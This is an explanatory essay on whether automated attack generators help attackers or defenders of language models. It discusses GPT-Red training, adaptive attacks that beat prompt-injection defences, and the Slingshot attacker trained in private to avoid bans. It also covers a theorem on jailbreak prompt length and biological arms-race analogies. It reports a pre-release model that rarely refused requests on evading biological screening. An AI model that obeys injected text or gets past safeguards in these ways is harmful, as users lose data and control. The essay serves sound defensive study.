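A strong attacker helps the defender only if training on its attacks works in a real product. OpenAI finished GPT-Red first and then added its attacks to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside the usual training tasks, rather than training the two models together by self-play. GPT-Red therefore could not adapt as GPT-5.6 improved, and the steady gains seen in the controlled experiments may not carry over. In OpenAI's products, each round of improving the attacker and then the defender takes a whole release cycle.

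GPT-5.6 withstood a larger share of attacks than earlier OpenAI models on every prompt-injection test that Wallace and colleagues report. They sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of work, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of attacks, and 89% at best. A large minority of attacks still worked on the hardest sets, although Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

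The largest gain was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks. In these, the injected text resembles the model's own private reasoning, so the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues report that the model's general abilities did not decline and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests.

In a new exercise on the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red could test its drafts on each target. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of its attempts succeeded against Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct injections succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time.

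This 4% is not directly comparable with the 84% against GPT-5.1. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, defines the newer rate as successes divided by queries to the target. If every query had the same 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten queries 32% of the time, and in fifty queries 85% of the time. Some scenarios are surely much harder than others, so the true figures are probably lower, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a far better than 4% chance of succeeding at least once.

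OpenAI also runs two older tests made of known attacks. They give a longer history, as the share of attacks withstood:

| Model | Attacks through connected apps | Stronger attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

It's hard to say how much of this progress came from learned attackers. The paper says their use in product training began with GPT-5.2, but the company's post says it began with GPT-5.3. If the post is right, something else caused the largest jump in the first column. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI has not published a version of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks.

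GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, which allows a rough comparison. In the system card, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors, though it regards that test as provisional. Prompt-injection robustness improved a lot over the same period. This fits with GPT-Red having caused the gains, but it also suggests that they don't extend much beyond the attacks it was trained on.

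Developers can use the attacks they find to improve the safeguards around a model as well as to train it. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. In a later post on preparing its next model, OpenAI says it used jailbreaks from automated red-teaming to improve the coverage of the safeguards around GPT-5.6. A developer can usually change a filter faster than it can retrain a model, so improving safeguards may be the quickest way to benefit from an attack generator.

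### When somebody else writes the attacks

A weakness of most of these results is that GPT-Red or one of its relatives both supplied the training attacks and graded the result. GPT-5.6 could have learned to resist that family's attacks and still be vulnerable to attackers that work differently. Wallace and colleagues held back attacks, tasks and whole domains from training, which guards against simple memorization, but GPT-Red was still the strongest attacker in their tests. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

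They also replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6. None worked, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success. Replayed attacks are a weak test, however, because their writers aimed them at older models and could not revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted. Gray Swan later tested GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying 1,810 selected attacks from its early 2026 competitions, which were held before GPT-5.6's release. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0%, averaged across scenarios. A perfect score on the 2025 attacks was evidently a poor guide to the model's performance against attacks a few months newer.

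Generators trained elsewhere did better still. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red broke Luna on 2.94% of queries, the lowest rate among the three GPT-5.6 models. If every query had that same chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten tries 26% of the time. The generator that Yin and colleagues trained partly on Luna succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases. The scenarios differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Yin and colleagues also found Terra much harder to break than Luna, while GPT-Red broke Terra slightly more often, so a model's apparent robustness depends heavily on which attacker tests it.

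Some of the competition's results are more encouraging for defenders. A developer's generator can protect users only if it finds the weaknesses that outsiders find, and OpenAI's did in at least one important case. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attacks into 27 strategies, and fake chain-of-thought had the highest success rate. OpenAI's generator found the same type of attack independently.

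They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus. Attacks that beat a strong defender therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share, which makes them especially valuable as training data. A developer whose own model is already robust is well placed to collect them. Attackers can also use this finding, since an attack that breaks the most robust model has a good chance of working on all the others.

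Robustness in the competition depended more on who had trained a model than on how capable it was. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31, not statistically significant). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to model family and training recipe. If that is right, developers can make models more robust through better training, without waiting for more capable models.

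### Google's experience with Gemini

Google took a similar approach before GPT-Red existed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind used attacks found this way to fine-tune Gemini 2.5. Wallace and colleagues group this with earlier work that relied on prompted attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in few environments.

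A few months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models in the competition. Scenarios where the agent operated a computer through screenshots, in which 16.2% of attempts succeeded, contributed much of this result, but the model would have come last even without them. So a well-funded developer had trained its model against adaptive attacks, with full access to it, and the product was still easier to hijack than its rivals. The training may well have helped, but nobody entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without it, so the competition can't settle that. The training evidently did not cover enough of what human attackers would try.

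When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that difference comes from the test itself, because the collection included attacks that participants had written for Gemini 2.5 Pro but none written for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Results since GPT-5.6

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. In the model's September 2026 system card, OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that robustness to direct injections reached 99.99%. The company has retired the two older tests in the table above because recent models score too high for them to be useful.

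On OpenAI's own test, the failure rate for indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. Gray Swan's test showed a smaller improvement. Astra's estimated failure rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%, a factor of three and a half. Astra's safeguards were also switched on during this test, so the model's training may not account for all of the improvement. Still, an outside organization found a real gain between two successive models, as the flywheel view predicts.

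In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI partly addressed the problem of a developer grading its model with its own attacker. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused at high rates. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could adapt over several turns and differed substantially from those used in training. OpenAI built or chose all of these attackers, but the results are better evidence of general robustness than anything it had published about jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

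The gains have been uneven across models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports on a model whose results OpenAI published in October. If all three models took the same test, GPT-6 Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra and is only slightly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan kept updating the outside test with further rounds of the competition through August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty invites the public to attack agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should be a harder test of the defender's case, because participants can respond to changes made by the latest training.

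Robustness can also decline from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the system card for OpenAI's November release, which reports that OpenAI adjusted when its models refuse high-risk requests after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the outer filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, though earlier pre-release models had refused more often. After SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Because OpenAI had access to the model before outsiders did, it had time to fix the weakness before the public release on November 17.

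## The view that learned attackers help the attacker more

People who think the attacker gains more can accept that OpenAI's models have become harder to hijack. They argue that this kind of progress is never enough, because an attacker needs only one input that works and the defender has to stop every one. The developer must also commit to a defence when it releases a model, and attackers can then study that defence and design attacks around it. Attackers can use any text, so the developer cannot test every possible attack. It also cannot make the model refuse everything unusual, because customers want a model that does their work. People who hold this view conclude that there will always be openings, and that a cheap generator mainly helps attackers find them sooner.

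### One opening is enough

The idea that an attacker needs only one opening is older than language models. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, illustrates it with a program that has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds far more, but has probably missed the attacker's. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding the attacker's, but his own assumptions give 10,000 and 1%, which makes the defender's position even worse.

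Attack generators make this kind of testing cheaper for both sides. If both can test k times as much, the attacker finds about k bugs a year, and the defender misses each of them with probability e^(−0.01k). The number of bugs that still work for the attacker is then about

k × e^(−0.01k)

That is about 1 bug when k is 1, 37 when k is 100 and 0.05 when k is 1,000. Cheaper testing therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once the defender has found nearly all the bugs. The calculation assumes that the number of bugs is fixed and that the defender repairs each one immediately without creating new ones. Both assumptions may fail for a language model, and nobody knows how many weaknesses a model has left.

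Anderson mentions that the defender might overcome this disadvantage if a single repair removes a large group of bugs, or if the developer makes the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. In AI, adversarial training is an attempt at a broad repair. Some agents keep the critical part small by making their plan before they read any outside data, so injected text can't change which actions they take.

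Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, rejects the idea that defenders must be perfect. Gaynor argues that defenders win when an attack costs more than it brings in, which is Herley's profit condition from the defender's side. Defenders can limit what an intruder can reach, and they can monitor for intrusions. Monitoring reverses the truism, because a single mistake can expose an attacker who has to stay hidden. This argument applies best to criminals who want a steady income, and less well to someone who needs a dangerous answer only once.

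### Attacks designed around a known defence

The best evidence that attackers benefit from studying a defence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates (ASRs) in their creators' own tests. Those tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak search programs. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the ASR was above 90% for most of the 12.

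They used four kinds of attack. They tried the gradient method, which uses the model's internals to calculate which wording changes would help, against only one defence. For reinforcement learning, they trained an attacker model with GRPO and let it revise its attack over five rounds, with a score after each. In the search method, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth kind came from more than 500 people who entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

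The attacker trained by reinforcement learning faced four defences and beat them all:

- RPO adds a specially optimized text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient method 96%.
- Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The attacker succeeded every time.
- StruQ trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attacker succeeded in every case here too.
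- Data Sentinel checks whether an input distracts a second model from repeating a secret key. Its creators reported that it missed almost no attacks. The attacker got past the check and made the target do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues used search and human attackers on the other eight defenses. One was a larger version of Meta-SecAlign than the one PISmith attacked. Its creators reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. The remaining seven are added to an existing model, and the table gives their AgentDojo results for two models.

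| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
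| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (runs the agent again without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, but the search beat them in most cases. GPT-5 Mini stopped every fixed attack even with no added defence, yet the search succeeded 75% of the time. People did better than the search, with at least one person succeeding in each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, compared with 69% for the search. The best individual had a 75% success rate.

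A defender can object that these attackers had unrealistic resources. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, and they state that they wanted to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. When the search attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could hide.

Nasr and colleagues do report some figures on how many attempts an attack takes. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, the largest increase for that model. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the protection. In one scenario of the human competition, MELON cut the success rate per submission against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, which raises the average number of tries per success from 9 to 250. Against GPT-5 with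 little reasoning, the rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. A defence that they count as broken can therefore still greatly increase the number of tries an attack needs, although not reliably.

Another objection is that many of the 12 defences were small research projects, while real products combine several layers. This is partly right, though Model Armor is a commercial Google product. Nasr and colleagues also tested some combinations, and the search still succeeded 64% of the time against Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard in front of it. But their automated attackers never faced a provider that bans suspicious accounts. The researchers also left out agents that plan before reading outside data, because attacks on them would fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

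The results are weaker evidence against the flywheel than they may appear, because all three defences that relied on training used attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues themselves point out that in image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness when the trainer kept optimizing the attacks throughout. OpenAI's self-play experiments follow that approach.

### When thousands of people attack

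A month-long competition in spring 2025 used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large developers, so the objection about small research projects doesn't apply to it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, at $2.77 of prize money for each success. Participants repeatedly got every model to break its rules, and they produced every target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

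Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With a single query, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 queries, most models had failed on nearly all of them. One attack template, in which only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. An attacker with a good collection of old attacks may not need a generator, at least against models that have not been trained on those attacks.

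These models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra did much better in Gray Swan's later test. The competition also gave attackers unusual freedom. Participants averaged about 900 attempts each, which a provider that monitors its accounts would probably notice.

Limiting the number of tries can make attacks much less successful. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used 21 scenarios to test attackers that read the target's earlier responses and change their approach. When only the attacker's first turn counted, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. The targets had no memory of earlier attempts. A provider that kept track of failed attempts could make it much harder for an attacker to learn from them.

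### Practising where nobody is watching

A learned attacker weakens the argument from bans because it can make most of its mistakes before it reaches the real target. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained such an attacker, a seven-billion-parameter model called Slingshot. It talks to a larger agent and tries to get the agent to misuse its tools, for instance by revealing private data. Slingshot has no tools of its own and sees only the agent's replies and shortened tool results.

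During training, Slingshot earned a reward of 1 if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the forbidden action. A judge model added up to 1 more for a coherent strategy, so Slingshot could learn even while successes were rare. The reward fell by half if the agent refused and by 60% if it ended the conversation. Training needed no examples of successful attacks and took 156 A100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $310 at an illustrative $2 an hour.

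Nellessen and Kachman tested Slingshot on 41 tasks outside its training set, all of which had been extremely hard for the untrained model. Slingshot succeeded on 67.0% of tries. The same model, untrained but with strategy advice in its prompt, succeeded on 1.7%. On tasks that they solved at least once, Slingshot took an average of 1.3 tries to first succeed, and the untrained model took 52.3.

This matters for bans. Suppose a provider catches and bans an attacker after 10% of failed tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the attacker succeeds before a ban with probability

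p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

An attacker that succeeds on 1.7% of tries has a 15% chance of succeeding before it is banned, while one that succeeds on 67% of tries has a 95% chance. A ban is therefore a good defence against an attacker that needs many guesses, but it does little to stop one that rarely fails.

Slingshot made about 118,000 attempts in training. It saves attempts overall only after about 2,300 successes, according to the break-even formula (118,000 / (52.3 − 1.3)). But the training attempts all ran on the researchers' own machines, where no provider could see them. An attacker who fears a ban might make many private attempts to avoid fifty visible ones.

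The plan depends on attacks transferring from one model to another. Slingshot trained only against a Qwen model, yet it succeeded on 57.8% of tries against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of its success against Gemini was due to a weak target, since the untrained model succeeded on 40.7% of tries with a plain prompt that gave no attack advice. Slingshot almost always failed against three other models, with success rates of 1.0% on Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% on GPT-5 Nano and zero on Claude 3 Haiku. The untrained model did slightly better on all three when given attack advice.

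Nellessen and Kachman conclude that attackers have a worrying advantage, because a strong defence requires retraining on a massive scale while a strong attacker costs very little. Their transfer results support this only for some targets. Slingshot converged on short, command-like messages, which some models obeyed and others refused nearly every time. A developer who sees such messages in testing can train against that single pattern, and the models that resisted Slingshot suggest that this training can work.

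### Why some attack should always exist

For a language model, the set S in Mądry's formula has no clear limits. *Position* (2025), a paper on the slow progress of research into attacks on AI models, argues that language models make the problem harder to define and to solve, because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure. A developer therefore can't state exactly what counts as a failure.

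A theorem from 2023 goes further and gives conditions under which a successful attack must exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ is a badly behaved component, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The weight α is the bad component's share before the user types anything. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1, very bad, to +1, very good. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

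- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt whatsoever, the bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of that ratio averages more than β.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

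(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

This works because a prompt changes the weights of the two components. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Each sentence that is typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by roughly e^β, so a few sentences can outweigh a tiny α. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.4 if α is one in 100 million, so five sentences are enough. If the bad component is 100,000 times rarer, with α at one in 10 trillion, the formula gives 6.7, so the attack needs seven sentences, only two more. These values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

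Safety training may even help the attacker. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, β was about five times larger for a safety-trained Llama 2 model than for the version without that training. A larger β shortens the attack, so they conjecture that the training might make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to trigger.

The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt. A popular summary, that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability, leaves out this assumption. If training taught a model to return to good behaviour after any hostile text, the model might contain no such component, and the theorem would not apply.

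Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the length of a working prompt, not the computation needed to find one. The proof obtains its prompt by sampling from P₋, but nobody can separate a real model into these components, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. Five sentences contain perhaps 100 word fragments. With 100,000 choices for each, there are 10^500 possible prompts, and an attacker might never find one that works. Encryption is secure for a similar reason, since the right key always exists but trying all the keys would take too long. No language model has a comparable guarantee that the search is hard, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not be called secure in that sense if it can be broken with a day of work on a cluster of GPUs.

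Wolf and colleagues did find an easily made substitute for P₋ in one case. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable, then fed its sentences to the original model, whose behaviour changed after about three of them. An attacker could do the same with other behaviours. However, the resulting prompts are openly bad text, which a filter has a good chance of catching, and the theorem covers only the model, not any filters or account checks around it.

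### The cost of blocking more

A defender could stop many more attacks by accepting more false alarms. PIGuard was the most effective filter in the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether such filters would keep their advantage if defenders tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notes.

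Agents that plan before they read outside data avoid much of this problem, but they can only do tasks where the plan doesn't depend on what they read. An assistant that has to follow the instructions in an email from the user's manager, for example, can't plan everything in advance. Anderson foresaw a similar commercial difficulty. He thought software companies would resist keeping the critical part of a system small, because it would make applications harder to develop.

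Training against one kind of attack may also leave a model more vulnerable to another. Slingshot succeeded on 39.2% of tries against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, but on 11.5% against the Llama model it was built from. Plain requests from the untrained attacker showed the same pattern, succeeding on 20.0% of tries against Meta-SecAlign-8B and 0.4% against the Llama model. Meta-SecAlign relies on a separate channel for untrusted data, but Nellessen and Kachman ran it without one and put the attacker in the user's position. Its training may have made it follow user instructions too readily. GPT-5.6's much larger training programme seems to have avoided the more obvious side effects, such as needless refusals.

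## The view that neither side wins: Red Queen coevolution

People who hold the third view can accept most of the evidence for the other two. They agree that developers make their models harder to attack and that attackers find ways around the new defences, but they think each side's progress cancels the other's. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers have watched parasites and their hosts adapt to each other over hundreds of generations and have developed ways to test whether either is getting ahead.

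### Running to stay in the same place

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", based on how long different groups of organisms had lasted before dying out. His data covered 25,000 groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He found that a species' risk of extinction did not depend on how long it had already existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes the law as

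N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number that survive after t million years, and λ is the extinction rate. Because λ is constant, a species that has lasted 50 million years is as likely to die out in the next million years as a new one. With an invented λ of 0.1 per million years, half the species die out within 6.9 million years (ln 2 / 0.1), and half of the rest within another 6.9 million.

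This is surprising, because a species that has had longer to adapt should be better at surviving. Van Valen's explanation was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are adapting too. When a predator gets faster, its prey are worse off until they also get faster. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place."

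Biologists soon questioned the law. Solé notes that it still seems to fit some well-preserved groups, but describes a rival theory, the Court Jester, in which large-scale change comes mostly from unpredictable events such as shifts in climate. The mechanism has held up better over short periods and between species that harm each other. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, explain that two species competing for the same food tend to evolve apart, which weakens the conflict. A parasite can't weaken the conflict this way because it needs a host.

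In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how one side may still get ahead. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one misses only its dinner. Natural selection therefore acts more strongly on rabbits, which may evolve faster. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* points out that with parasites, selection usually acts more strongly on the attacker, since a parasite that fails to infect generally dies, while an infected host often survives in worse health. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, contrasts the life-dinner principle with the rare-enemy principle, which holds that prey that seldom meet a particular predator are under little pressure to evolve a defence against it.

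It's not obvious which side has more to lose when the target is an AI system. A failed attack may cost the attacker a few cents, while a successful one may expose a user's private data, so the life-dinner principle seems to favour defenders. But the user bears much of that loss, and only the developer can retrain the model. The rare-enemy principle would favour attackers when they use methods that hardly anyone has used yet, because developers have less reason to prepare for them.

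### Two genetic models

The Red Queen hypothesis leaves open whether later generations are better than earlier ones or merely different. Biologists distinguish these cases with two models of how a host's genes determine which parasites can infect it. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* links the gene-for-gene model with races that escalate and the matching-allele model with races that cycle.

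In a gene-for-gene system, a host can add defences and a parasite can add ways to overcome them. A parasite infects a host if it can overcome every defence the host has. With two possible defences, A and B, the results are:

| | Host with no defence | Host with A | Host with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic parasite | infects | fails | fails |
| Parasite that overcomes A | infects | infects | fails |
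| Parasite that overcomes A and B | infects | infects | infects |

Each row includes every success in the row above it, a pattern biologists call an arms race. The newest parasite is therefore better than its ancestors against all hosts, and the newest host resists everything its ancestors resisted.

An arms race stops when another defence would lose a host more offspring than it saves. Suppose infection halves the number of a host's offspring, and successive defences reduce that number by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The first defence is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of infection by more than 10 percentage points, because half of 10 is 5. The second has to lower it by more than 20 points, the third by more than 40 and the fourth by more than 80. New defences may still be possible when the race stops, but hosts that have them leave fewer offspring than hosts that don't.

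In a matching-allele system, no type is better overall. An allele is a version of a gene, and a parasite infects only hosts whose allele matches its own:

| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite 1 | infects | fails | fails |
| Parasite 2 | fails | infects | fails |
| Parasite 3 | fails | fails | infects |

If 70% of hosts are of type 1, 20% of type 2 and 10% of type 3, parasite 1 can infect seven times as many hosts as parasite 3, so it spreads. Type 1 hosts then suffer most and become rarer, while the other types become more common. Parasite 1 loses its advantage, and eventually an old type of host or parasite becomes successful again. Biologists call this fluctuating selection.

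Real systems lie somewhere between the two models, and AI defences probably do too. Training a model to ignore commands in any web page could work like a new defence in the first table, since it might stop many attacks without weakening the model elsewhere. Meta-SecAlign seems closer to the second table, because it apparently became more willing to obey a hostile user.

Brockhurst and colleagues add a third possibility, the "chase", in which the host keeps evolving new traits and the parasite follows. Because both can change in many directions, they needn't keep escalating the same traits or return to earlier ones. This may be the closest match for attacks on language models, because an attacker whose usual method stops working can try another language, a false identity or a hidden image.

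### How a time-shift experiment works

Suppose a parasite infects 60% of hosts this year and 60% ten years later. Both species may have stopped evolving, or both may have improved by the same amount. Comparing parasites only with hosts from the same time can't distinguish these cases, as *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains.

A time-shift experiment avoids this problem by testing one side against past, present and future versions of the other. The experimenter preserves samples, for instance by freezing bacteria, and revives them later. In an escalating race, parasites from a host's future do best against it and parasites from its past do worst. In a cycling race, the parasites' success alternately rises and falls as the time between the two samples increases.

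The size of the time shift matters a great deal. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, show this with a model that has two types of host and two matching types of parasite. If each sample comes from a single moment, the average share of hosts that a parasite population infects is

1/2 + A × A′ × cos(C − B × D)

A and A′ measure how far the host and parasite populations swing between types, B is the speed of the cycle, C is how far the parasites lag behind the hosts, and D is the time shift. For example, suppose A and A′ are both 0.4 and the parasites lag by an eighth of a cycle.

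| Time shift | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of a cycle | 50% | 61% | 66% |
| Half a cycle | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| A whole cycle | 61% | 61% | 61% |

All three rows describe the same cyclical arms race. The first looks like escalation, and the last looks as if nothing has changed. Only the middle row shows that both old and new parasites lose their advantage. Gandon and colleagues conclude that an experiment has to cover a fairly long period to distinguish a cyclical race from an escalating one.

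OpenAI's checkpoint test of attackers and defenders was also a time-shift experiment. Its results look like escalation, but a cycle much longer than the training run could have produced them too.

### Bacteria, viruses and water fleas

The best-known laboratory example uses the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Buckling and Rainey grew the two together in 2002, regularly transferring some of the mixture to fresh liquid, and tested phages and bacteria from different times against each other. Gandon and colleagues report that phages from two transfers earlier, about 14 bacterial generations, infected bacteria less often than contemporary phages, while phages from two transfers later infected them more often. Buckling and Rainey also compared samples taken at intervals of ten transfers, and the results still fitted an escalating race.

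The escalation didn't last. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) studied the same bacterium and phage for longer, measuring which phages could infect which bacteria and tracking changes in a phage gene that affects infection. In *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, Koskella and Brockhurst (2014) divide the result into two phases. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, bacteria came to resist more kinds of phage and phages came to infect more kinds of bacteria. After about 250 generations, both of these increases levelled off, and different specialized types became common and then rare in turn.

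Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. Bacteria often resist phages by altering molecules on their surface, which impairs those molecules' other functions. Phages that can infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. The two sides cycled instead of escalating because further escalation would have harmed each more than it helped.

Conditions in which defences reduce fitness less should therefore keep an arms race going for longer, and several experiments support this. Brockhurst and colleagues describe how the same bacterium and phage escalate in nutrient-rich liquid but cycle from the start in soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues varied nutrients directly and found that adding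 more moved the populations away from cycling.

If AI follows the same pattern, the type of race depends on how much computing each new defence uses, how many false alarms it causes and how much ability the model loses. These drawbacks seem to vary widely, as they were large for the PIGuard filter and apparently small for GPT-5.6's training on generated attacks. Escalation could therefore continue for some time if developers rely on training, but stop early if they rely on strict filters.

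The clearest example of cycling in nature comes from a pond in Belgium, where the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that infects it both leave dormant forms in the mud. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of this mud and cut them into two-centimetre slices, each covering two to four years (*Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*). They hatched water fleas from the eggs in each slice and exposed them to parasites from the same slice, the one below and the one above.

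On average, contemporary parasites infected 65% of the water fleas, compared with 55% for parasites from the older slice and 57% for those from the newer one. Parasites had adapted to the hosts of their own time and lost some of their ability to infect them within a few years. Infectivity did not rise overall through the core, even though the parasites kept evolving.

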